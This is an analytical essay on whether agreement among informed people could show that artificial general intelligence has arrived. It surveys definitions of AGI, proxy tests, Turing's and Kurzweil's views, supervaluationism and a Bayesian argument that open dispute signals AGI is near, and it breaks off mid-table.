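# Can agreement tell us that artificial general intelligence has arrived?

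## What AGI has been taken to mean, and what a test of it would have to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with abilities as broad as a human's. It contrasts with narrow systems, such as chess programs, which do only one kind of task. Several companies say they aim to build AGI. But people who use the term disagree about which abilities count, which humans to compare a system with (an unskilled adult, a professional, or the best person alive in each field), and how closely the system has to match them.

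These differences became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, and that he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. That raises the question of whether agreement could settle the matter. Under one proposal, the no-dispute test, a system counts as AGI once no informed and reasonable person denies that it is. To judge this proposal or its rivals, we need to know what people have meant by "AGI" and what we can fairly expect of a test.

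### From a paper on arms races to a company mission

An early use of the term comes from military studies. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud (1997) used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take over wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need human intelligence. They did not have to be conscious. Gubrud feared an arms race run by factories and armies that no longer depended on people, who get tired and sometimes refuse, so he cared about whether a machine could replace a human brain in running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

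The researchers who made the term popular arrived at it independently of Gubrud. *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (Goertzel, 2011) recalls that Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, thought "Real AI", the working title of a book he was preparing, was too controversial, so he e-mailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love the phrase but liked the other suggestions less, and he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. A newsletter essay on the term's history, *agi (disambiguation)*, dates the coinage to 2002 and quotes Goertzel's own loose definition. It requires an AGI to have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control as well as competence, and to learn to solve problems that it did not know about when it was built.

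The label also implied criticism of other AI research. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that researchers adopted it because they thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, heard it as a pejorative for everyone else's research, some of which, including work on teaching computers to play games, later helped advance machine intelligence.

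Legg later founded the company DeepMind with Demis Hassabis. Hassabis named AGI as his ambition on a conference stage in August 2010, hesitating before he said the letters, according to a magazine profile reposted by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers. OpenAI wrote the term into its charter in 2018, but by then its meaning had narrowed. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had predicted machines that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. According to Mitchell, common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, and AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. A system could therefore come closer to being AGI without improving, because the definition had become less demanding.

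### The main families of definition

Most definitions in use today belong to one of three families:

- **Cognitive:** the system matches or exceeds people across mental tasks in general, as in "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", the wording of OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*.
- **Economic:** the system does most paid work better than people do. OpenAI's charter has "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
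- **Learning:** the system acquires new skills efficiently. This is the approach of François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks.

OpenAI has therefore used two of the three families. The economic family is older than the company, since the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson had already proposed an "employment test", which would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Besides breadth, the charter requires that a system work without a person directing every action, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out.

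Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system gains skill over a range of tasks, after allowing for what its makers built in, how much experience it has had, and how far the new tasks lie from the ones it already knows. Two systems with equal scores on a task can therefore differ greatly in intelligence if one practised a million times and the other ten. This measure sets no threshold, so anyone who wants to turn it into a definition of AGI has to add one. The obvious candidate is a person's efficiency.

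A single system could count as AGI under some families of definitions and not others. Suppose that a company has trained a system on millions of recorded working hours from each of several hundred occupations. It works unsupervised for weeks, drafting contracts, keeping accounts, writing software and, through robots, welding and packing. In occupations that together account for most of the economy's wages, it does better than the people who used to hold the jobs. Then a legislature introduces an unfamiliar kind of tax. A new clerk learns the forms in an afternoon, but the system needs a hundred thousand worked examples, which do not exist yet. It also cannot follow any story with more than four characters, though most ten-year-olds can.

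People who accept all the same test results could still disagree about whether this system is AGI. Someone who holds the charter's definition would say it is. A follower of Chollet would say it isn't, because its skill comes from an enormous amount of practice. Someone with a cognitive definition would first have to decide how many gaps the word "generally" allows. The system's trouble with stories rules it out if it must match people at nearly everything, but not if matching them at most things is enough.

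Such a system may be impossible to build. *agi (disambiguation)* argues against purely task-based views on the grounds that most jobs are more than bundles of tasks and require initiative, dealing with other people and adapting to change. If that is right, a machine that learned as badly as this one would fail at most work too, and the families would agree more often in practice than they do in theory, though only experience with real systems can show how often.

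### Definitions and proxy tests

A definition of AGI states what it is for a system to be AGI. A proxy test is an observable sign that people use as evidence that a system is AGI, and it can be useful without defining AGI. Doctors use fever in the same way. It is evidence of an infection because the two often occur together, but the infection itself is a microbe multiplying in the body. The "coffee test", which people often credit to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, is a proxy. A machine passes if it can enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee, but supporters of the test need not believe that general intelligence consists in making coffee.

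Fever also illustrates how proxies fail. Heatstroke raises the temperature without infection, which is a false positive. Some patients, often elderly ones, have a serious infection but no fever, which is a false negative. Fever may also start days after the infection, so a doctor who waits for it gets the right answer late. For AGI, a false positive is a verdict that AGI has arrived when it has not, a false negative is a failure to recognise a system that is AGI, and late detection is a correct verdict that comes after people needed it. Late detection is easy to overlook because a test can always give the right answer eventually and still be useless to people who had to act sooner.

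A laboratory can often grow the microbe from a patient's sample, so doctors have been able to compare cultures with temperatures and learn how often fever is a misleading sign of infection. Nobody can check the signs of AGI this way, because there is not yet a system that everyone accepts as an example of it. We can only ask why a given sign should go with general ability, and whether the link holds for machines.

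An exam score may not mean the same thing for a machine as for a person. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do much that the exam did not cover. A machine with the same score may have repeated material from its training data, and Mitchell warns in Scientific American that it may not be able to do what a person with that score could. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, treat this as a question of external validity, which is whether a measurement corresponds to the real-world thing it is supposed to capture. They think the vagueness of "AGI" makes the problem worse, because researchers who have not specified what they are looking for can read almost any good result as a sign of it.

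The launch of Astra provided a real example. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules and goal of a game-like environment that it has never seen, without instructions. Human testers solve essentially all of these environments. Business Standard reports that the same Astra model scored 99.9 per cent in a set-up that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up, which removes that memory after each move so that models from different companies can be compared fairly. Both scores are valid, but they measure slightly different things, and none of the definitions above settles which one a judge of AGI should prefer. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, declined to treat even the higher score as proof of AGI, arguing that the benchmark's environments are closed and bound by rules in a way that the real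 world is not.

GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks across 44 occupations, is a closer proxy for the charter's definition. A critical newsletter article, *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, notes that OpenAI left GDPval out of Astra's launch materials. It concedes that a high score would not have proved Brockman's claim either, because the test consists of single tasks and a job goes on for months. It is fair to criticize the evidence for his claim because of the omission, but the omission isn't evidence that the claim is false.

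### What people disagree about

Two people who dispute whether a system is AGI may disagree about what the system can do, what "AGI" means, or what matters. These disagreements look alike from the outside because in each case one person says yes and the other says no.

Disagreement about capability is the easiest to resolve. When Astra came out, Fried noted that it was not yet clear how well the model could handle advanced real-world tasks without critical errors. Longer trials can show this, and people who disagree widely at first should move closer to agreement as the results arrive.

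Trials cannot settle a disagreement about what a word means. For example, days before Astra's launch, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term"; Brockman then told reporters that he believed Astra met the bar. Both men presumably had the same information about the model, and Altman's complaint was about the word. Brockman did not insist on the term. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes as a sign that AGI has become a marketing term. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published that April, still gives the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but does not define AGI. Disputes of this kind end when the parties agree on a definition, or drop the word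 and describe the system directly.

Often, though, people resist a stipulation because something they care about depends on it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement over the meaning of AGI reflects different goals for society, and they single out the charter's emphasis on economic value as contentious. The history of the term largely supports this. Gubrud was worried about war and defined AGI by its capacity to replace people in war and industry. Goertzel wanted to revive a research programme and required self-understanding. Holden Karnofsky, who was concerned with AI's effect on society, preferred a different term, "transformative AI", for any system that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, even if it lacks many human abilities. More data would not have led the three to a common definition, because each chose the feature that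 mattered for his purpose.

People may agree that AGI has arrived while meaning different things by it, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the illusion of consensus. Their agreement is then weaker evidence than it seems. Dissent can mislead as well. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". On that view, no system could count as AGI whatever it did, so a denial from someone who holds it is not evidence about the system. A test that relies on opinion has to distinguish such denials from those of people who have watched the system fail.

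### Who needs a verdict

For many purposes, nobody has to decide whether a system is AGI. A hospital considering buying one needs to know how well it does the hospital's work. People need a verdict when they have attached consequences to the term, most clearly in contracts. Until April 2026, for example, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft made certain payments depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Forecasters who give a date for AGI also need a rule for deciding afterwards who was right, but a verdict that comes a year late does them little harm. Timing matters much more for OpenAI's charter, which promises that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Applying that clause requires a judgement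 before AGI exists, so a test that only detects its arrival would not help.

The choice of definition also matters to lawmakers, because it changes which systems a rule covers. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that a regulation to fit all the definitions is "simply impossible". Lawmakers can also write rules that don't use the term. Around ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, OpenAI published an essay proposing that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds (summarised in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*). OpenAI would base those thresholds on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and other evaluations, and the criteria for passing the first would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

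## The view that AGI has arrived when nobody can reasonably deny it

Supporters of the no-dispute test do not try to settle what "AGI" means. They expect that a system will eventually be so capable that disagreement over definitions stops mattering. The idea mostly turns up in conversation. For example, *agi (disambiguation)* quotes a friend of its author who, when asked what AGI is, answered, "We'll know AGI when we see it," and compared it to "that court case about obscenity". He meant Jacobellis v. Ohio (1964), in which Justice Potter Stewart of the US Supreme Court declined to define hard-core pornography but wrote that he knew it when he saw it, and that the film in question was not it. Stewart wrote only for himself. Most of the other justices also voted to overturn the conviction, but no line of reasoning won a majority. Under the no-dispute test, one person's confident recognition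 is not enough, because another informed person may look at the same system and disagree.

The friend's answer did not convince her. She wrote that if people still cannot settle disputes about nipples and UFOs, it is hard to see why they would agree about intelligence. She expected a company to declare that it had AGI and people to argue online over whether it counted, while the outside world looked much as it had the day before.

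Nobody appears to have published a full defence of the test, or to have proposed that the first undisputed system should serve as a reference implementation, meaning a working system used as the standard for judging others. *AGI considered harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains another short version: the comparison between machines and people will be "entirely blurry until it isn't". The case for the test therefore has to be reconstructed, partly from what Alan Turing and Ray Kurzweil wrote about thinking machines and partly from the philosophy of vague words.

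### Turing's poll and Turing's forecast

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked "Can machines think?" He argued that if the meanings of "machine" and "think" came from how people commonly use the words, the answer would have to come from a survey such as a Gallup poll. "But this is absurd," he wrote. He replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before.

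Later in the paper, however, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He also believed that by the end of the century educated opinion and the use of words would have changed so much that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".

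Turing's second forecast was about what people would say, and he did not offer it as a reason to think they would be right. The forecast is therefore compatible with his earlier rejection of public opinion. He called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", so he can hardly have meant later opinion to answer it. Similarly, a botanist can predict that shoppers will go on calling tomatoes vegetables without thinking that this answers any botanical question.

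He also thought little of the opinions that a poll in 1950 would have collected. In his view, people had seen thousands of machines, each built for one narrow purpose and most with very little memory, and had concluded that all machines must be like that. He expected them to have seen better ones by the end of the century, and he hoped to speed up the change in opinion. Jack Copeland, introducing a reprint of Turing's paper, cites Turing's friend, the logician Robin Gandy, who said that Turing meant the paper less as philosophy than as propaganda.

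A supporter of the no-dispute test can accept both of Turing's remarks. A poll taken today would mostly record the views of people who have never examined a system that might be AGI, whereas the test depends on what people think once they have examined one. The test also requires more than a majority. If 90 per cent of informed people said a system was AGI and the rest had good reasons to disagree, the system would fail.

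### Who must agree, on what, and for how long

As a writer in The New Atlantis complained, Turing never said how many observers a machine has to convince to pass his test, what qualifications they need, how long they get, or how many times the machine has to convince them. A test by agreement is open to the same complaint unless its supporters specify these details.

Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, came closest to this view, though he was writing about the Turing test rather than AGI. *Passing the Turing Test*, from his book *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), begins with two imaginary news stories. In one, a university announces that its program has passed the test, Marvin Minsky praises the achievement, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, admits that he was wrong. In the other, which Kurzweil thought much more likely, Minsky complains that the judge did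 not know the field and had too little time, and Dreyfus dismisses the report as hype and challenges the researchers to use him as the judge. Kurzweil concluded that there would first be a period in which a machine had arguably passed but experts disputed the method. The matter would be settled only when, in his words, "no reasonable person familiar with the field" questioned the result.

Something like the second story happened in June 2014, when the University of Reading announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy writing in his second language had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil had bet $20,000 that a machine would pass by 2029, so he had a reason to agree. He rejected the claim anyway, partly because each conversation had lasted only five minutes, the length Turing had specified in his forecast.

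Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes a more demanding test for AGI in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. He would run a system through tens of thousands of tasks that people can do, then give it to a few hundred of the world's leading experts for a month or two. If none of them found an obvious flaw, he would be fairly confident that the system was fully general. Hassabis already defines AGI as matching all the cognitive functions of the brain, and he would use the experts to check whether a system meets that definition. But his proposal specifies the number of judges, their qualifications and how long they would have, which Turing's did not.

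Together, these pieces give a usable version of the no-dispute test. A system is AGI if, for at least a year after independent researchers gain access to it, every reasonable person who knows what it can do answers yes when asked whether it is AGI. One year is an arbitrary figure, but the period has to be long enough for critics to find serious faults. Some faults will not show up in a shorter trial because most jobs go on for months.

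The question also has to be whether a particular system is AGI, not whether it is perfect. Fridman worried that experts would soon take a system's achievements for granted and fix on one weakness, although people have obvious weaknesses too. Some of his own listeners, he said, think he is bad at talking. An expert who finds a flaw should therefore also say whether a person with the same flaw would still count as generally intelligent.

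GPT-6 Astra did not pass this test when it came out. On September 6, 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that within hours Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

If Marcus had kept quiet, that would not have meant he agreed, because people stop objecting for many reasons. Turing pointed out that nobody can observe another person's thinking directly, and that instead of arguing about it forever we adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Such a convention can end an argument without changing anyone's mind. Other people stay silent because they cannot check the claim. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally* imagines a company announcing AGI while keeping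 the system to itself. Most veteran researchers could not refute the announcement without access to the system, but they would have no good reason to believe it either.

Words also change their meaning. In his interview with Fridman, Hassabis refers in passing to "thinking systems", meaning models that get smarter when they have longer to work on an answer, and Fridman does not object. Turing's second forecast has come true in a sense, since people in the industry now speak of machines thinking and nobody contradicts them. But Hassabis and Fridman were using a technical term, not siding with Turing against those who said that machines could not think.

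For these reasons the test should count only people who actually say that AGI has arrived. Former critics who explain what changed their minds, as Dreyfus does in Kurzweil's first news story, are the most informative because people are reluctant to admit mistakes.

### Why agreement could be good evidence

A system's abilities do not change when a critic changes his mind, so agreement cannot be what makes a system AGI. Agreement can still be a sign that a system is AGI, which would make the no-dispute test a proxy test. Its supporters would then have to explain why agreement should be correlated with being AGI. The best explanation available comes from a theory of vague words.

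"Tall" is a vague word. Suppose that the acceptable cut-offs for calling a man tall lie between 180 and 190 centimetres. A man of two metres is tall on every acceptable cut-off, a man of 160 centimetres is tall on none, and a man of 185 centimetres is a borderline case because he is tall on some but not others. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), the philosopher Kit Fine proposed that a sentence with a vague word in it is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Philosophers call this view supervaluationism. One of its attractions is that we can call the two-metre man tall without first choosing a cut-off.

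People who argue about AGI often disagree in this way. In December 2024 Vahid Kazemi, who worked at OpenAI, wrote that the company had already achieved AGI. *Have We Achieved General AI* (2024) reports that he granted its models were not better than any human at any task, but thought they were "better than most humans at most tasks". He was using a lenient definition of AGI. Someone with a stricter definition could agree with him about what the models could do and still deny that they were AGI.

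Suppose that everybody who judges a system knows what it can do and correctly applies an acceptable definition of AGI. A person can then reasonably deny that the system is AGI if and only if it fails the definition they hold. Reasonable dispute therefore ends exactly when the system passes every acceptable definition, which is also when "this system is AGI" becomes true by Fine's standard. Agreement would be evidence that AGI has arrived because it would mean that the system had passed all these definitions, including those that sceptics hold.

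The argument is also a reply to the worry about an illusion of consensus, in which people agree that AGI has arrived but mean different things by it. If a hundred people each check a system against their own definition and all conclude that it passes, the differences between their definitions make the result more convincing, just as a bridge is more likely to be safe if it has passed inspection under several countries' rules.

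Dispute could still end because the people who hold some acceptable definition retire or lose interest, even though the system fails that definition. Supporters can avoid this problem by asking whether anyone *could* reasonably deny that the system is AGI, rather than whether anyone does. That makes the test fairer but harder to apply, because we would have to identify reasonable objections that nobody has made, not just count the people who object.

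A system that passes every definition of AGI is AGI, whether we regard the definitions as ways of sharpening one vague word or as separate meanings. Some critics will say that the definitions are too different for the first reading, and that "AGI" is more like "bank", which has separate meanings for money and rivers. But Fine proposed the same rule for ambiguous sentences, which he thought were true if they were true on every meaning.

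### Five definitions and three systems

The argument is easier to check with an example, which uses OpenAI's charter, Chollet's measure, Hassabis's standard and two definitions based on skilled workers. *Researchers Propose a Taxonomy for Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* describes Google DeepMind's scale of AI performance, on which a system is "competent" if it does better than half of skilled people. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposes a "Turing-AGI Test". A judge designs several days of work at a computer, such as training as a call centre operator and then taking calls, and the system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. We can turn this test into a definition by saying that an AGI is any system that could pass the test whatever job the judge chose.

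The first of the three systems is a chess program. The second is the imaginary system from the discussion of definitions, which outperforms people in most occupations but is very slow to learn the rules of a new tax and cannot follow a complicated story. The third, also imaginary, outperforms specialists in nearly every occupation, including physical work. It learns an unfamiliar job as fast as a good recruit, has no obvious gaps, and has proposed a new theory in physics that experiments later confirmed.

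| What a system must do to be AGI | Chess program | System trained on recorded work | All-round system |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: work autonomously and outperform people at most economically valuable work | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind's "competent" level: beat half of skilled people over a wide range of tasks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Turing-AGI Test: learn any computer-based job in days and do it as well as a skilled person | No | No | Yes |
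| Chollet's measure, with a human threshold: learn new tasks with as little practice as a person | No | No | Yes |
| Hassabis: match the brain's cognitive functions consistently, including invention | No | No | Yes |

On Fine's theory, the chess program is clearly not AGI, the all-round system clearly is, and the system trained on recorded work is a borderline case. Its score of two out of five does not make it 40 per cent AGI, and a score of four would not make it AGI by majority. One person could deny that it is AGI by pointing to the new tax, and another could affirm it by pointing to the wages it had replaced, without either being mistaken. Anyone who denied that the all-round system is AGI would need a definition that is not in the table.

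A commenter on *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, a forum post, defines AGI in terms of AIs that build Dyson spheres, vast structures that would surround a star and capture its energy. If that definition is acceptable, the all-round system becomes a borderline case too. This is a weakness of the supervaluationist argument. The strictest acceptable definition determines when AGI arrives, so people who hold a very demanding definition can postpone the verdict for as long as they like. Forrester makes a similar complaint about Marcus, who helped develop a definition of AGI but relied on ten requirements from a bet in the dispute over Astra. Forrester thinks several of those requirements look more like superintelligence.

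Supporters need a principle for excluding such definitions. Fine required any acceptable way of making a word precise to respect the clear cases, so no cut-off for "tall" may exclude a man of two metres. The clear cases of general intelligence are people. If no human being could satisfy a definition, it seems to define something else, which would rule out a definition that requires a Dyson sphere.

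But the principle excludes more than its supporters would want. No single person outperforms other people at most economically valuable work, and nobody is better than half of all skilled lawyers, welders, composers and accountants. The principle would therefore rule out the first two rows of the table, including the best-known definition in the industry. The system trained on recorded work would then be a clear failure rather than a borderline case, while the verdicts on the chess program and the all-round system would stay the same. So the test can be fairly robust for extreme cases even if people disagree about which definitions are acceptable, but it is of little use for systems in between until they agree.

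### People who will never agree

Some people might keep denying that AGI exists no matter what a system did. If the test requires everyone to agree, a few of them could prevent it from ever being met.

Turing discussed the objections that God gives souls only to human beings and that thinking machines would be too dreadful to believe in. He remarked that people who held either view would probably not be interested in any criteria. A reader of *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near* compared the arrival of AGI to the Second Coming, saying that if the Lord floated down from heaven and gave a speech on Capitol Hill, many Christians would call him an impostor. Another reader pointed out that the Gospels warn of false messiahs who perform great signs. A believer who heeds that warning has a reason to distrust the signs that would convince other people.

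The natural reply is that the test counts only reasonable people, and that a person whose denial no possible evidence could change is not being reasonable about this question. We can find out who they are by asking critics in advance what would change their minds. Kurzweil reports that Dreyfus had an answer: he would concede that he had been wrong for his whole career if a machine fooled him when he was the judge in a Turing test. His denial was informative because he had said what would end it. (Dreyfus died in 2017, before any machine had a serious chance.)

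Asking in advance also helps with critics who keep changing their demands. Turing described people who grant that machines can do everything mentioned so far but insist they will never do some further thing, such as fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, or do something really new. A critic who has to name that further thing before the trial cannot replace it afterwards without everyone noticing.

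Other lasting denials are about consciousness rather than AGI. Geoffrey Jefferson, a surgeon whom Turing quotes, would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Someone who holds his view today could agree that a system has abilities as broad as a human's while denying that it feels anything. Under most definitions in use, that person has agreed that the system is AGI.

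These replies deal with people who are dogmatic or are answering a different question. They help less with a critic who names clear conditions in advance but sets them very high. Marcus's denial that AGI has arrived should count if his ten requirements are fair, but not if they describe superintelligence. We need a view about what AGI is to decide between these, and supporters of the test hoped to do without one. Whether that makes the test circular depends on how they pick out the reasonable people.

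### A verdict that comes too late

The more practical objection is that people will need the answer before everyone agrees. Kurzweil expected that people would first claim in the first decade of this century that a machine had passed the full Turing test, and that the controversy would last for at least several decades after that. He thought a machine would pass beyond dispute sometime between 2020 and 2070. In a later book he conceded that machines would have crossed the threshold long before a broad consensus formed.

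On Fine's theory, it is not yet true that AGI has arrived when a system meets only some of the acceptable definitions. People who withhold the verdict are therefore late only if a system already meets every acceptable definition and they have not noticed or will not admit it.

The theory also implies that there may be no single arrival date for agreement to lag behind. Each definition picks out a first AGI, but different definitions pick out different systems, perhaps years apart. *AGI considered harmful* compares this to physical work, arguing that it is meaningless to ask when machines began to outperform people at mechanical tasks. Yet nobody doubts that they do now. Similarly, someone could say that AGI has arrived without being able to say when.

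This will be little comfort to people who lose their jobs to the system trained on recorded work. It could replace most of a country's employees while philosophers correctly described it as a borderline case of AGI. The objection from lateness therefore succeeds against using the no-dispute test as an alarm.

The test can confirm that AGI has arrived once nothing urgent depends on the answer, for instance to settle a bet. People who have to act sooner can use the separate rows of the table. A labour ministry might prepare for a system that meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, while a regulator who fears machines that teach themselves new skills might watch for one that meets Chollet's. Neither needs anyone else to agree that the system is AGI. They would probably have to act during a loud argument about it, because informed people start to disagree when a system meets its first acceptable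 definition. Some observers treat that disagreement itself as a warning.

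## The view that open dispute is itself a sign that AGI is near

*Disagreement on AGI Suggests It’s Near*, a January 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, compares AGI to a holiday in New York. Friends who live far away can easily agree to go, since any convenient airport will do. As the holiday gets closer, they discover that some of them meant the state and others the city, and they go on to argue about which neighbourhood to visit and which show to see. Once they are in Times Square, "Let's go to New York!" no longer helps them decide where to go. According to the post, the same thing has happened to the term "AGI". People were arguing so widely about whether AGI already existed that the author thought it had to be very close.

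The author, who writes as tangerine, thinks we can learn something from the fact that the argument about AGI has started, whereas supporters of the no-dispute test wait for it to stop. The evidence is contention, which means open disagreement among informed people about whether AGI exists. Disagreement about what AGI will be like, or when it will come, is different, because people can disagree about those things for decades while everyone accepts that no existing machine comes close.

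### What contention does to a probability

In the comments, tangerine restated the analogy using Bayes' law, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let p be the probability that AGI has arrived, as we judged it before we noticed any contention. How far contention should move us depends on how much more likely it is if AGI exists than if it doesn't. tangerine expresses this as a ratio:

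V = P(contention given no AGI) / P(contention given AGI)

By Bayes' law, the probability of AGI given contention is

P(contention given AGI) × p / [P(contention given AGI) × p + P(contention given no AGI) × (1 − p)]

If we divide the top and bottom by P(contention given AGI) × p, this becomes

P(AGI given contention) = 1 / (1 + V(1 − p)/p)

If p and V are both 0.1, contention is ten times as likely with AGI as without it, and it raises the probability of AGI from 0.1 to 0.53. If V is 0.5, the probability rises only to 0.18. If V is 1, it stays at 0.1, because contention is equally likely with or without AGI. The calculation is simpler in odds, because contention multiplies the odds against AGI by V. When p and V are both 0.1, those odds fall from 9 to 1 to 0.9 to 1, which is slightly better than even in favour of AGI.

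tangerine remarks in passing that the posterior, meaning the revised probability, decreases with the prior p. That is a mistake. With V at 0.1, a prior of 0.01 gives a posterior of 0.09, a prior of 0.1 gives 0.53, and a prior of 0.5 gives 0.91. The more likely we thought AGI was to begin with, the more likely we should think it is after seeing contention. The formula itself is correct, and one of tangerine's own replies to critics depends on reading it the right way round.

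Describing V as a measure of a term's vagueness is a bigger problem. "A just society" is very vague, but people under every government argue about whether theirs is one, so contention is nearly certain whether or not the society is just, and V is close to 1. For tangerine's argument to work, the term must be one that people seldom argue about until something like the event has happened. "We are in New York" is such a term for people at home in another country. Whether "AGI" is one depends on how much people would argue about it if AGI were still a long way off, and most of the objections in the comments bear on this.

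### The objections and the replies

One reader answered that people disagree heavily about what the Second Coming will look like, so by the same reasoning it must be near. tangerine replied, not very seriously, that the event is so vaguely defined that it might as well have happened, and that some churches preach that it has. The more serious reply was that the Second Coming has a much lower prior probability than AGI, at least among the forum's readers. If its prior is one in a million and V is 0.1, contention raises the probability to about one in a hundred thousand, which is still negligible. This reply depends on the posterior rising with the prior.

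tangerine could also have said that the reader was describing the wrong kind of disagreement. Christians differ about what the Second Coming will look like, but few of them think that it has already happened in full. (Another commenter supplied the name for that position, hyperpreterism.) There is therefore not much contention, in the relevant sense, for anyone to explain.

The reader whose definition of AGI requires Dyson spheres pointed out that other people's arguments about AGI were no reason to expect Dyson spheres soon. Tangerine agrees in *All of tangerine's Comments + Replies*, the forum's collection of the author's answers. Dispute is evidence about the average interpretation of a term, and it is relevant to a private interpretation only to the extent that the two are similar. For example, defining "AGI" as receiving a million dollars doesn't make someone more likely to receive the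 money.

Suppose a reader privately defines AGI by the appearance of Dyson spheres within a decade, which has a one in a thousand chance of happening if AGI in the ordinary sense exists and no chance otherwise. If contention raises the probability of AGI in the ordinary sense from 0.1 to 0.53, the probability of Dyson spheres rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 5 in 10,000. The reader has learned something, but not enough to act on. Many people who ask about AGI are in a similar position because they really want to know about unemployment or war. Contention helps them only if AGI in the ordinary sense would make those things much more likely.

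A third reader thought that both hypotheses were too underspecified to have probabilities. tangerine replied that people use every word in slightly different ways, which does no harm as long as the interpretations tend to come true together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) discusses a more academic version of the objection. If systems go on being excellent at some things and poor at others, forecasters have no single quantity to follow and no agreed way to combine the different abilities into one score. The reply there is that a strict definition, "performs all tasks at the level of a human expert", remains coherent however uneven a system's abilities are, and that an uneven system hasn't met it yet.

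That reply suggests a way to repair tangerine's argument. We can choose one definition, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, and let p be the probability that a system meets it. V is then the ratio for that definition, and every probability in the formula has a definite meaning. But each definition then has its own answer. Contention might be good evidence that a system meets a lenient definition but poor evidence that it meets a strict one.

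### Does contention add anything to what we already know?

The friends argue about theatres because they know when they are leaving. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so people must have begun to argue about the details for some other reason. tangerine suggested that it is enough for some people to think AGI is close. In the holiday story, one friend says it is time to buy the Broadway tickets because the trip is next month, and another says, "I thought we were going the month after!" Similarly, some people say that the current situation matches their idea of AGI, and only then do others find out that they had a different idea. tangerine thinks that if they had found out at the beginning, they would soon have started using different words.

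A critic in the same exchange replied that everyone already knew people disagreed about how near AGI is, and did not see what the disagreement added. This is a good objection. In the formula, the prior p has to leave out whatever caused the contention. Suppose an AI researcher has read about a system's test results and raised her probability of AGI from 0.02 to 0.1. Her colleagues then begin arguing about the same results. If she puts 0.1 into the formula and raises it to 0.53, she has counted the results twice. But for someone who cannot interpret the results, such as a pension fund manager, the argument among experts may be the best evidence that something has changed.

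The critic offered another explanation for the contention. People used to treat certain achievements, such as beating anyone at chess, as signs of AGI. When machines managed them but still did not seem like AGI, people had to say more exactly what they had meant. On this account, an argument breaks out whenever a system passes a popular proxy test, even if the test was a bad one and AGI is a century away. Hype and commercial motives could have the same effect. Each of these causes makes contention more likely when there is no AGI, and so raises V.

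### Far, near and arrived

The post's title is about AGI being near, but the formula compares only AGI with no AGI. In the holiday analogy, the friends were already arguing about theatres before they left home. If AGI is similar, contention is common while AGI is near but has not arrived, and those cases count as "no AGI". tangerine's claim that contention is far less likely without AGI therefore conflicts with the analogy meant to support it.

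Three states fit the analogy better. The numbers in this table are only illustrative.

| State | Probability beforehand | Chance of contention in this state | Probability after contention | Probability after no contention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
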